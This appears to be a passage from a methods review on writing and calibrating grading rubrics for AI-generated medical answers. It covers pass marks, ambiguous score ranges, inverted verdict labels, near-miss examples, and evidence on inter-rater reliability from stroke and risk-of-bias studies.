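If each of four required elements appears independently in 90% of the answers that experts accept, a rule requiring all four wrongly fails about 34% of those answers. With two required elements, 81% would pass, and with ten, only 35%. A rule requiring all four would pass 90% of acceptable answers only if each element appeared in about 97.4% of them. Requiring any three of the four would pass about 95%, even with each element appearing in only 90%.

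Omissions are probably not independent, since a terse answer is likely to leave out several things. If the same 10% of answers lacked all four elements, 90% would pass. If no answer lacked more than one, only 60% would pass. The true figure lies between these limits and moves towards 90% as omissions cluster.

The grader's own mistakes compound in the same way. If it has a 95% chance of recognizing each element that is present, an answer containing all four has only an 81% chance of passing (0.95⁴). If both kinds of failure occur, and all failures are independent, about 53% of the acceptable answers pass.

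The diabetes study by Baek and colleagues shows how partial credit softens a strict rule. Graders received three versions of the requirement for a full mark. The strict version required three explicit elements: a fact about the particular patient, a clinically appropriate action and a practical next step. The moderate version required one explicit fact about the patient and one practical element. The lenient version accepted appropriate and safe advice even if its connection to the patient was only implied. The condition for a zero stayed the same, so only the threshold for a full mark changed.

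When the graders also had a list of the decisions that the advice should cover, average scores were 4.2 to 8.2 points out of 100 lower with the strict version than with the lenient one, depending on the grader. Advice that no longer earned full credit could still earn half. If every change was from full to half credit, the stricter wording affected about 8% to 16% of the marks. In a pass-or-fail rubric, the same changes would have lowered scores by twice as much.

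### Thresholds that nobody defined

Many rubrics list scores without defining the boundaries between them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) studied a 100-point rubric for Korean argumentative essays. Three university students of Korean language and literature used its 16 criteria to score 30 essays, six by school students and 24 by language models. The criterion for whether an essay had enough evidence described a score of 5 (sufficient) and a score of 1 (present but insufficient), but not 2, 3 or 4.

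Of the 1,440 scores, 47 fell between the descriptions printed in the rubric, even though the readers had helped write it. Park and Han tested the effect by moving all 47 scores down to the nearest described value, and then up. No group's average changed by more than 1.6 points, while the models' essays led the school students' by about 18. The gaps in the scale therefore did not affect that comparison, though a point or two could change whether an essay close to the pass mark passes.

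A scale with only two values can also have an undefined threshold. For natural Korean phrasing, the rubric's scores were 5 for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate". One reader gave all six of GPT-4o's essays a 0 and another gave all six a 5. Both used the scale as printed, but they disagreed about what counted as appropriate. Spelling had a numerical threshold, with 10 points awarded if errors came to less than 1% of the words. A threshold that clear leaves little room for disagreement, but every reader gave every model-written essay the full 10 points, so the spelling score could not distinguish one model's essays from another's.

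Definitions can also overlap. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers to 63 questions about HIV from 0 to 5. They defined quality in ranges such as 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3, hoping that the grader would use fractional scores, but it mostly returned whole numbers. Because neighbouring ranges share these numbers, a score of 2 could mean the top of one range or the bottom of the next.

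Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues recommend reading the scores as a rough order of quality. They expect the imprecision to add noise rather than favour any model, because the same grader applied the same rubric to every model. That is plausible, but a shared rubric does not guarantee it. For example, the grader might resolve the overlap differently for long and short answers. Even a fair comparison between models would not show whether a score of 2 is good enough.

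A comparison with four clinicians, who rated nine of the answers, fits this reading. On potential harm, GPT-4o ranked the answers much as the clinicians did (a rank correlation of 0.82), but its safety scores were on average 1.22 points higher. On comprehension of the question, the rank correlation was 0.69 and weighted kappa was 0.38, and GPT-4o scored more harshly than the clinicians. A grader can rank answers well and still put many of them on the wrong side of a pass mark. Nine answers are too few to establish why the scores differed, and vague ranges are only one possible cause.

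### How explicit requirements change the scores

The diabetes study by Baek and colleagues compared grading against explicit requirements with grading by the graders' own sense of quality. Four open-weight models wrote treatment advice for 16 invented patients. Each model then graded all of the advice on seven questions, such as whether it suited the patient's other illnesses and whether it dealt with side effects. The models graded every piece of advice with and without a patient-specific rubric that three senior diabetes specialists had checked.

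Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 out of 100 on all seven questions. With it, the averages fell to between 27 and 66, and the range covering the middle half of the scores became 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide. The largest drop, almost 50 points, was on cost-effectiveness, where the rubric required the advice to satisfy Korean health insurance rules. Without information about those rules, a model can easily give a high score to advice that merely sounds economical.

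The rubric also widened the gap between better and worse advice. Baek and colleagues had produced some of the advice with reference documents and some without. Graders preferred the advice produced with documents by 10 to 17 points when they had no rubric and by 20 to 72 points when they had one.

This is good evidence that a rubric stops graders from scoring nearly everything in the seventies, but much weaker evidence that the lower scores are more accurate, because no clinician scored the advice for comparison. The documents and the rubric also covered the same clinical decisions, which favored the documented advice. Graders with the rubric scored each element separately, while the others gave a single score from 0 to 100. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the rubric's content and the scoring format.

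The rubric also did not make the graders interchangeable. Gemma 4 went from being the most lenient of the four without the rubric, with an average score of 84, to the strictest with it, with an average of 39. Nemotron's scores varied more than twice as much between repeated runs with the rubric as without it. Scoring by elements may contribute to this variation, because changing one verdict by one step moves the score by 12.5 points on a question with four elements.

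### A pass mark for the whole answer

Zheng and colleagues apply an "any k of n" rule to a whole answer. In ClinConsensus, an answer that satisfies fewer than 10 of its case's 30 criteria receives no credit. From 10 upwards, an answer that satisfies s criteria receives

credit = (s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria therefore scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%.

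Zheng and colleagues based the pass mark on physicians' answers. They picked 285 cases at random, asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer them, and had a separate group of physicians score the answers against the rubrics. The answers satisfied 10.19 criteria on average, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10. They kept automated graders out of this step so that a model would not help set the mark it would later apply.

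The median was 9, however, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. Zheng and colleagues present the mark as an anchor for how much an answer covers and say that it is not a universal safety threshold. That reading is right because the procedure measured what physicians typically write, and nobody judged which answers were good enough. Physicians also satisfied only about a third of the criteria that other physicians had written, which shows how much more a rubric can include than its writers' colleagues would put in an answer.

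A second problem is that the mark came from human graders, while the benchmark's main grader is GPT-5.1, which is stricter. On the same 82,500 decisions about models' answers, two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria satisfied, and GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% satisfied. For a rubric of 30 criteria, that is about 15 or 16 for the physicians and 11 for GPT-5.1. A mark of 10 is therefore considerably harder to reach under GPT-5.1. Zheng and colleagues regard the scores as conservative, but the physicians' average no longer corresponds to the same standard.

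The 11 models tested satisfied 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria, but the pass mark of 10 lowered their scores to between 17.8% and 32.9%. Of the 27,500 answers, 2,608 satisfied 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero. However, the ranking of the models was nearly the same for pass marks from 6 to 16, and exactly the same when they were ranked by the share of criteria satisfied, with no pass mark. The choice of 10 therefore matters mainly for judging whether a particular answer is acceptable.

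Counting criteria, like any "k of n" rule, can pass an answer that lacks an essential criterion. An answer to a patient with chest pain could omit the emergency instruction and pass on ten other criteria. Zheng and colleagues found that answers could pass on generic merits, such as polite wording and disclaimers, in about half the cases, but only about 1% of passing answers did so. This is reassuring about padding, but it does not show that passing answers contain the one thing the patient most needs. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

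### Verdicts that run backwards

A criterion can describe a fault, and the grader then has to know whether "yes" counts for or against the answer. Suppose a reply wrongly assures the 58-year-old that the pain is muscular. Rubrics record this fault in different ways:

| Convention | Wording of the criterion | Verdict on the faulty reply | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative weight | "Assures the user that the pain is muscular" | Met | Subtracts points |
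| ProMedical's safety labels | "Assures the user that the pain is muscular" | Adheres | Counts as a violation |
| ClinConsensus | "Avoids assuring the user that the pain is muscular" | False | Earns nothing |

Each convention works if everyone applies it consistently. ProMedical inverts the labels on its safety criteria, so the grader has to switch between two meanings of "adheres" within one rubric. The safety formula also counts the safety criteria that an answer does *not* satisfy, which suits criteria that begin with "avoids" but is the reverse of the grading labels. If the labels aren't converted before they are counted, the formula will penalize harmless answers instead of dangerous ones.

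Graders do make this kind of mistake. Criterion C31 in HealthBench concerns answers that should not ask the user for more information. It has two steps, and an answer that seeks more context should fail each one. The final instruction is to return "true" if both steps pass and "false" otherwise. The grader must therefore turn "yes, it asks a question" into "fail", and "fail" into "false".

Before the experiment on clarified rubrics reported in *Agreement Without Alignment*, the researchers tried C31 on an invented exchange. A user asks where to collect a printed summary of a clinic visit and supplies all the information needed to answer. The bad reply asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply asked follow-up questions and should fail the first step. But it then returned "true" and added that the criterion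 was met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the bad reply, but it returned only a score, so the cause of its error is unknown.

The invented exchange shows that a grader can understand both the answer and the criterion and still return the wrong verdict, though not how often this happens. A more detailed definition of "follow-up question" would not have helped in that case, but a simpler output might. The grader could report only whether the answer asks a follow-up question, and ordinary software could turn "yes" into a fail.

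A criterion's direction also determines how an unusable grader response should be scored. Zheng and colleagues treat an unreadable verdict as "not met". For the criterion "avoids assuring the user that the pain is muscular", this default is cautious because it counts against the answer. If the criterion were "assures the user that the pain is muscular", the same default would record no fault in an answer that had not been successfully graded.

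## Positive, negative and borderline examples

The expanded chest-pain criterion ends with three examples, each a sample answer with its correct verdict. Definitions and thresholds describe answers in general, so a grader still has to decide whether they apply to a particular answer. An example gives the verdict for one answer, but the grader then has to work out which other answers deserve the same verdict.

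### What an example adds to a definition

Suppose a rubric contains the criterion "Tells the user to seek emergency care" and one failing example, "Call an ambulance if it gets worse." The criterion alone would allow either verdict on that answer. The example settles the verdict but doesn't explain it. A grader could conclude that the instruction must be unconditional, that the answer must explain the danger, or that the answer must be longer. All three rules fit the example, but they give different verdicts on other answers.

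Language models seem to generalise from examples by similarity. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories defined in a codebook, a written guide to what each category covers. Adding to the codebook the labelled texts most similar to the one being sorted raised the weighted F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 0.548 to 0.774 on reports of political violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on party manifestos. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison. On the two tasks where examples had helped most, giving each text the most common label among its nearest neighbours, without using a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the gain. Changing the examples' labels also shifted the models' predictions.

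Written definitions had less influence. In a test without examples, Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to another category's name, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". Mistral-7B followed the new definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept to the original category on 21% to 56%. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had already found that removing parts of a codebook, including its positive and negative examples, generally lowered the same model's score. In one comparison, however, removing the definition and leaving only the category's name raised the score.

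Swapped names would confuse people as well, and larger models may follow definitions better. Still, the result suggests caution when a rubric gives a familiar phrase an unusual meaning. If a physician counts a same-day appointment as "emergency care", a definition may not be enough to override the usual meaning, and an example of a passing answer that recommends a same-day appointment would help.

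Similar wording can also mislead a grader. If its only passing example is "Call an ambulance now", it may pass "Call an ambulance if it gets worse" because the two look much the same, even though the second instruction is conditional.

### Near-miss pairs for the chest-pain criterion

A clear pass for the 58-year-old would be "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." A clear fail would be "This sounds like muscle strain. Rest for a few days." Few physicians would dispute either grade, but the two answers differ in diagnosis, urgency and recommended action, so the examples don't show which difference determines the grade.

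A near-miss pair consists of two answers that differ in one respect and get opposite verdicts. Here is one for a physician who wants a plain pass or fail and would fail conditional advice:

| Answer | Verdict | Reading it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | Passes | The answer must also tell the user to rest or not to drive. |
| "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance if it gets worse." | Fails | Any mention of an ambulance is enough, or a warning about a heart attack is enough. |

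The passing answer rules out overly strict readings of the condition, and the failing answer rules out overly lenient ones. Because the two answers differ only in whether they meet the condition, a grader has little reason to attribute the failure to tone or a missing explanation.

The examples in the expanded criterion are less precise. "Go to an emergency department now" would pass and "See a doctor today" fails, but these differ in both place and time:

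| | Now | Today |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency department** | Passes | Not settled |
| **Own doctor** | Not settled | Fails |

The physician can fill the gaps by grading "Go to an emergency department today" and "See your own doctor now". If the second fails, it forms a near-miss pair with "Go to an emergency department now", and the pair shows the grader that the place matters even when the timing is right.

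Two answers that differ in one respect but get the same verdict are also useful, because they show that the difference doesn't matter. For example, the reply that mentions the ambulance only in its last line could be paired with a version that mentions it first. If the physician passes both, the position doesn't matter. If only the second passes, the pair shows an exception that the original criterion left out. These examples need to be as long as real answers, since an instruction is hard to overlook in a two-sentence reply.

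A few borderline examples will not settle every borderline case. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to judge whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each model received the same instructions with and without four examples: a clear case and a borderline case for each verdict. On answers that experts had labelled as either aligned or misaligned, the examples changed macro F1 by between −0.005 and +0.013 for three of the graders. The fourth, the Qatari model Fanar, had been very lenient, and with the examples the share of misaligned answers it caught rose from 26% to 45%. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly adjusted how strict the graders were.

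The graders also judged 711 answers that the experts had labelled "partially aligned". For each grader, Raad and colleagues subtracted the percentage it called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned. Without examples, the results ranged from −24.6 for the strictest grader to +81.6 for the most lenient, a spread of 106 points. Examples narrowed the spread to 70 points, which is a real improvement, but two borderline examples are unlikely to settle disputes about a declaration with 30 articles. Raad and colleagues also took their examples from existing answers rather than writing matched pairs. A single criterion such as "tells the user to seek emergency care" is much narrower, so a few well-chosen pairs might help more, though the experiment did not test this.

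### Examples in essay scoring and instruction following

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested examples on two tasks outside medicine, essay scoring and instruction following. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, graded school essays from three writing assignments and judged how well models had carried out 50 instructions, with five outputs for each. The human scores came from existing datasets and were based on the original rubrics, so only the automated graders saw the edited versions. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement between human and automated scores with Kendall's tau.

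For overall scores, the original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 sample essays, which Huynh and colleagues cut to three: one high, one medium and one low. The instruction-following rubric had no examples, so they added three. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change:

| Task | Change in examples | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 10–18 cut to 3 | 0.437 → 0.387* | 0.576 → 0.571 |
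| Response to a reading, general rubric | 10–18 cut to 3 | 0.695 → 0.687* | 0.700 → 0.699 |
| Response to a reading, task-specific rubric | 10–18 cut to 3 | 0.629 → 0.644* | 0.666 → 0.680* |
| Instruction following | 0 raised to 3 | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 |

If no scores were tied, GPT-4o's drop on the persuasive essays would mean that it ordered about 69% of essay pairs as the humans did, down from 72%. Removing examples did not always hurt. On the assignment with a task-specific rubric, both models did slightly better with three examples. Huynh and colleagues point out that the sample essays for the other two assignments came with explanations of their scores, unlike those for this one. Losing the explanations may therefore have mattered more than losing the examples. The type of rubric could also explain the difference.

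Huynh and colleagues also tested rubrics that score separate qualities, such as organization and word choice. These rubrics originally had no examples. In one version, the models scored all the qualities in one call, and in another they scored each in a separate call. A third, "edited" version used separate calls, added three examples and gave more context about how the essays had been written and scored.

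Comparing the edited version with the single call therefore mixes three changes, and separate calls alone can have a large effect. In instruction following, they raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 without any examples. Comparing the edited version with plain separate calls is more informative, because the two differ only in the examples and the added context. In that comparison, GPT-4o improved significantly on all 13 essay qualities, by 0.012 to 0.110. Llama improved significantly on two, got significantly worse on three and showed no clear change on the other eight. For word choice in the persuasive essays, the edits raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Testing the edits on GPT-4o alone would not have revealed that they made Llama worse on some qualities.

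In instruction following, the edited version did not differ significantly from separate calls for either model. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the sample essays answered the same assignment as the essay being graded, whereas the instruction-following examples involved different instructions and questions. This explanation fits the evidence on similarity. For a medical rubric, it favours examples written for the particular case over a standard set attached to every criterion.

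Overall, the results give some support to using examples. So does ResearchRubrics, which reported gains from concrete examples, according to *Agreement Without Alignment*. But tau compares only the order of the scores, so it would not detect a grader that scored every essay one point too high. A near-miss pair is mainly meant to put the pass mark in the right place, and Huynh and colleagues' figures cannot show whether examples did that.

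### When "for example" becomes a requirement

Criteria often contain their own examples, such as a few drugs or warning signs listed after "for example". A grader can mistake these for a checklist.

This seems to have happened in a case Geng and colleagues use to illustrate ProMedical's scoring. A medical student in Thrissur, India, reports recurrent suicidal thoughts and fears humiliation if classmates find out. The answer recommends two crisis hotlines, explains the law on confidentiality and names local hospitals. It received only "partially adheres" on a completeness criterion with a weight of 0.15. The stated reason was that it gave valid local hotlines but omitted "specific national examples (e.g., KIRAN) required by the rubric".

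This verdict has two faults. "E.g." introduces an illustration, so an answer should not lose credit for leaving out the KIRAN hotline. The printed answer also names KIRAN and gives its telephone number, so it would have met the requirement even if the rubric had required KIRAN. Geng and colleagues repeat the mistake in their commentary, describing the lost credit as a minor penalty for a missing hotline name. If a partial verdict earns half credit, the penalty was 0.075.

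Clearer wording could stop a grader from treating an illustrative example as a requirement, but it would not stop the grader from overlooking a name in the answer. A text search for "KIRAN" would have caught that error.

In *NPCBench*, a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct the grader that if a criterion uses "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not mention every item but must satisfy the core clinical concept. They also give the grader four worked examples, one of which accepts "skin itching" for a criterion that asks for pruritus, the medical term for itching. Under the rule about lists, an answer could pass with a suitable hotline other than KIRAN. The rule could also loosen some lists that the physician meant strictly. A physician who writes "gives the warning signs, including fainting and breathlessness" may well want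 both.

Writers can avoid the problem by saying how much of the list they require. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations, specify "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how much this choice can matter by splitting each "at least one of" criterion into separate criteria, dividing its points equally among them and regrading the same answers. For 52 of the 219 such criteria they examined, the answer contained exactly one item from the list, so it went from full credit to a fraction of it. In the conversations affected, average scores fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the models used. Dixit and Hosseini add that "at least one of" may be what the criterion's writer intended, and that clinicians must decide which scoring is better.

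Anyone who rewrites "for example" when expanding a rubric has to decide whether unlisted answers count. Even "at least one of the following" is stricter than the original. A suitable but unlisted hotline satisfies "a crisis hotline, for example KIRAN", but fails a rule that accepts only the hotlines listed.

### Who should choose the examples

ProMedical's expansion prompt supplies no sample answers, so the model has to invent its examples and their verdicts. If it misreads the criterion, its examples will probably repeat the mistake in its definition, and the agreement between the two could falsely reassure a reader. A physician should therefore decide the verdicts, though a model can help find answers worth showing to the physician.

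He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this division of labour on a codebook for labelling tutoring sessions. Each label's entry had separate fields for examples, near-hits, near-misses and non-examples. Six models used an early draft to label 6,595 utterances, and the researchers looked for the utterances on which the models disagreed most. They measured disagreement as

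D = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

where p is the share of models choosing a given label and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. With six graders and a pass-or-fail criterion, a 5–1 split gives about 0.25 and a 3–3 split about 0.39, the highest value possible with two verdicts.

He and colleagues then compared ways of using the experts' time. In one, a model proposed revisions and the experts edited them, but the model had no information about which side of a boundary the experts favoured. In another, experts answered general questions about the rules without seeing the transcripts. In a third, they labelled disputed utterances and explained their reasons, and a model used their answers to rewrite the codebook. With this codebook, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best version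 based on questions and 57.8% for the codebook that the experts had developed over six months. The result comes from one project, and the revisions changed definitions as well as examples, but it suggests that experts convey a boundary well by judging specific cases.

Answers that all graders already agree on are much less useful for this purpose. Suppose every grader passes "Call an ambulance now" and fails "Rest for a few days". These examples may prevent a gross misunderstanding, such as reversed labels, but they don't show how to grade "See a doctor today". *Agreement Without Alignment* took its example pairs only from items that all five graders had passed or all five had failed, so the examples could not show where a disputed boundary lay.

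Human scorers sometimes deliberately use clear-cut examples. In one of the essay assignments that Huynh and colleagues used, the guidelines require sample essays to be "solid, rather than controversial or borderline". But the middle scores have three samples each, from the top, middle and bottom of the range. From the top and bottom samples, scorers can see roughly how far a score extends without relying on a disputed essay.

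When graders share a misreading, an automatic procedure could adopt a wrongly passed answer, such as "See a doctor today", as a model answer. Searching for disagreement would not catch the mistake, because D would be 0 and the physician would never see the answer. The physician should therefore grade a sample of the unanimous answers as well as the disputed ones. The test set must then exclude any answer used as an example, because a correct verdict is weak evidence of a grader's accuracy if the grader has already been shown that verdict.

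## Inter-rater reliability and what explicit definitions have gained

Few researchers have had language models apply a brief and an explicit version of the same instrument to the same cases. Medical researchers have made this comparison with human raters for more than 20 years, because clinical trials depend on different doctors applying a scale in the same way.

### A structured interview for stroke patients

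The modified Rankin Scale grades disability after a stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (severe disability), with 6 for death. Each grade has a one-line description. A patient with grade 2 cannot do everything they used to do but looks after their own affairs, while a patient with grade 3 needs some help but walks unaided. These descriptions leave many cases unclear, such as whether a patient who manages alone, except that a daughter now pays the bills, needs "some help".

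Wilson, Hareendran and colleagues (2002), in *Improving the assessment of outcomes in stroke*, tested a structured interview that asks about five areas of everyday function. Two observers first graded 63 patients independently in the usual way. They then trained in the interview and used it to grade 58 of the same patients eight weeks after the first assessment. Exact agreement rose from 57% to 78%, and weighted kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.93. The kappa used quadratic weights, which count a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. One observer gave significantly lower grades than the other in the first round, but Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference in the second.

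*Comparing the properties of traditional and novel approaches to the modified Rankin scale* (Tvrda, Mavromati and colleagues, 2024) reports unweighted kappas of 0.44 and 0.74 for the same study. The brief version's weighted kappa was much higher than its unweighted one because most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The unweighted figure is the better guide for a pass-or-fail criterion, since two verdicts either match or contradict each other.

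A larger study, *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale across multiple raters* (2005), found an even bigger gain. Fifteen raters from three stroke centres assessed 113 patients in pairs. Exact agreement was 43% with the usual method and 81% with the structured interview, and kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.74. Two raters also graded patients twice, and each agreed well with their own earlier grades under either method (kappa 0.81). Experienced raters seem to have read the one-line descriptions consistently, but differently from one another. The same part of the study found no sign that repeating the assessment improved agreement, so practice alone probably does not explain the gain.

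Some of the improvement in the stroke studies may come from training, since the raters had trained in the interview before using it. The fixed questions also gave raters more similar information, because two people who question a patient in their own way may hear different things. An automated grader reads the same answer whichever rubric it has, so some of the gain may not carry over to automated grading.

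### Contrary results with the same scale

Both studies used the brief version first. *Exploring the reliability of the modified rankin scale* (2009) avoided this by randomly assigning each patient to a standard or a structured assessment. Pairs drawn from three research nurses and four stroke physicians carried out 100 paired assessments, 49 of them structured. The two methods did not differ significantly. Quinn (2010), in *Improving outcome assessment for clinical trials in stroke*, gives the kappas as 0.50 with the structured interview and 0.64 without it. With about 50 patients per group, the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, a gain as large as the one in the 15-rater study looks unlikely for these raters, who had trained in the standard scale and may already have interpreted it similarly.

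Tvrda and colleagues list seven studies that give an unweighted kappa for both the standard scale and a more explicit version:

| Year | Explicit version | Kappa, standard | Kappa, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Structured interview | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 2003 | Structured interview | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 2005 | Structured interview | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 2009 (randomized) | Structured interview | 0.64 | 0.50 |
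| 2009 (another team) | Structured interview | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 2012 | Simplified questionnaire | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | Revised simplified questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Agreement improved in five of the seven comparisons. All three large gains came where agreement on the standard scale was below 0.5. Where it was above 0.6, agreement rose slightly or fell with the explicit version. Chance explains some of this, because a study that happens to get a low first figure will tend to get a higher second one. But we would also expect this pattern if explicit wording gives raters a shared interpretation that some groups already have. If the same is true of rubrics, expanding them would help most with criteria on which graders currently disagree a lot, and may do harm elsewhere.

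The measured benefit of a structured interview also depends on the choice of statistic. An earlier review of ten studies, *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale*, reported a higher unweighted kappa for structured interviews than for the standard scale (0.62 versus 0.46), but a slightly lower weighted kappa (0.87 versus 0.90).

Across the 46 studies in their review, Tvrda and colleagues found the highest reliability with the Rankin Focussed Assessment, which draws on several sources of information about the patient. Its pooled kappa was 0.94, against 0.55 for the standard scale, but the higher figure came from only two studies, and the published results overall show signs of publication bias. Agreement also rose after standard training became available, from a pooled kappa of 0.56 to 0.69, and raters who use the newer instruments have usually had that training. Tvrda and colleagues also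 list the Focussed Assessment among the newer versions that sometimes showed poor validity, so its high agreement does not establish that it is the best measure of disability.

### Written instructions for judging bias in trials

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, provides a tool for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. Agreement between reviewers using the original version could be very poor. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers assessed 109 physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's own ratings, and kappa for the overall judgment was 0.02. Kappa was 0.62 for one fairly concrete item, how the trial generated its random sequence, but −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for the catch-all item "other bias".

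Cochrane released a revised risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, in 2019. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* explains that the revision was meant to make assessments more reliable. The tool divides the judgment into five domains, asks several "signalling questions" in each, and provides algorithms to help raters convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. An expanded rubric likewise replaces a broad judgment with explicit steps.

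The steps did not produce much agreement. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied the tool to 70 trials. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall judgment, 0.45 for the randomization process, and 0.04 for one form of the question about departures from the intended treatment. The raters had trouble with new terminology and with the wording of the signalling questions, and they often knew too little about the subject of the trial. A more detailed instrument can therefore add terms that raters must interpret and still require knowledge they lack.

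*Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, added instructions written for one review, of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. Four raters first applied RoB 2 to five trials, with a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote an implementation document with instructions for answering the signalling questions for this condition and treatment. According to an earlier conference report, *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues), the document took account of the types of outcome and the clinical context. With the document, kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11.

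The increase from −0.15 to 0.42 is large, but the two values come from different trials, and the last 11 may have been easier to judge. On the same five trials, kappa rose only to 0.11, even though the raters had already discussed those trials at length. Five trials are also too few for a precise estimate, and the study had no comparison group of raters who practised without the document. The study suggests that case-specific instructions can help a general instrument that is working poorly, but it does not establish how much.

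Assessments also became faster with the document, as the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Preparing the document, including the first round of ratings, took about 40 hours. If the document, rather than practice, accounts for the whole saving, a team would recover those hours after about 19 assessments. Saving time matters little with an automated grader, so the experts' hours have to be justified by more accurate verdicts.

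Few of these studies test whether instructions bring raters closer to experts as well as to each other. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*, a pilot study, did so by randomly assigning four inexperienced raters to minimal training or to intensive training with standardized instructions, then comparing each pair's agreed ratings of 56 trials with those of two experienced raters. Across the items of the original tool, kappa with the experienced raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after standardized training. The lower end of the range rose most, which again suggests that instructions help most where raters do worst. But with only two people in each group, one unusually careful rater could have produced much of the difference.

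### Yes-or-no questions about health advice

A Google study is the evaluation of AI answers most similar to the stroke comparison. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compared two ways of grading answers about metabolic health, which covers diabetes, heart disease and obesity. One used Likert scales, on which a rater picks a number, for example from 1 to 5. The other replaced each broad rating with several narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, a rater might say whether an answer mentions the patient's blood sugar instead of rating how well it uses the patient's data.

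Raters agreed significantly more on the yes-or-no version, as measured by the intraclass correlation. The full list of questions took people too long, so Metwally and McDuff had Google's Gemini model remove questions irrelevant to the case. The shortened version kept the higher agreement and took about half as long as the Likert scales, for both experts and non-experts.

This is a real comparison of a brief instrument with an explicit one, though it changes more than the wording. The explicit version also has a different scale and many more questions, and adding questions can raise reliability even if none of them is especially clear. Suppose several questions measure the same quality, each has an intraclass correlation of r, and the raters' errors are independent. The correlation for the average of k questions is then

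R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and ten questions, R is 3/3.7, or about 0.81, so total scores would agree well even though verdicts on any one question agreed poorly. The total may be enough to compare two models, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular answer tells a patient with chest pain to get emergency care.

The filter also warrants some caution. Gemini's decisions about relevance matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Agreement between raters barely changed when Gemini did the filtering instead of people, and Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough. But agreement between raters can't show whether the filter wrongly removed a question, because none of the raters score that question. The filter uses the answer as well as the patient's query, so it might drop a question about emergency care because the answer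 didn't mention emergency care.

Metwally and McDuff also ran a test that does not depend on agreement between raters. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, they had a model answer health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once without key measurements and with instructions not to use personal data. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the second set of answers lower. With Likert scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent. The narrow questions evidently helped the grader detect missing information, at least when it was the kind of personal detail the questions covered.

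### Clinicians and models with the same definitions

Other studies report high agreement on a detailed instrument without testing a brief one, so they do not show how much of the agreement comes from the explicit definitions.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. They judged five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the person to human help. A form with 30 defined items led them to one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Four language models then rated the same conversations using the same item text.

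| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Each model with the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four models with each other | 0.78 |
| Each model with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

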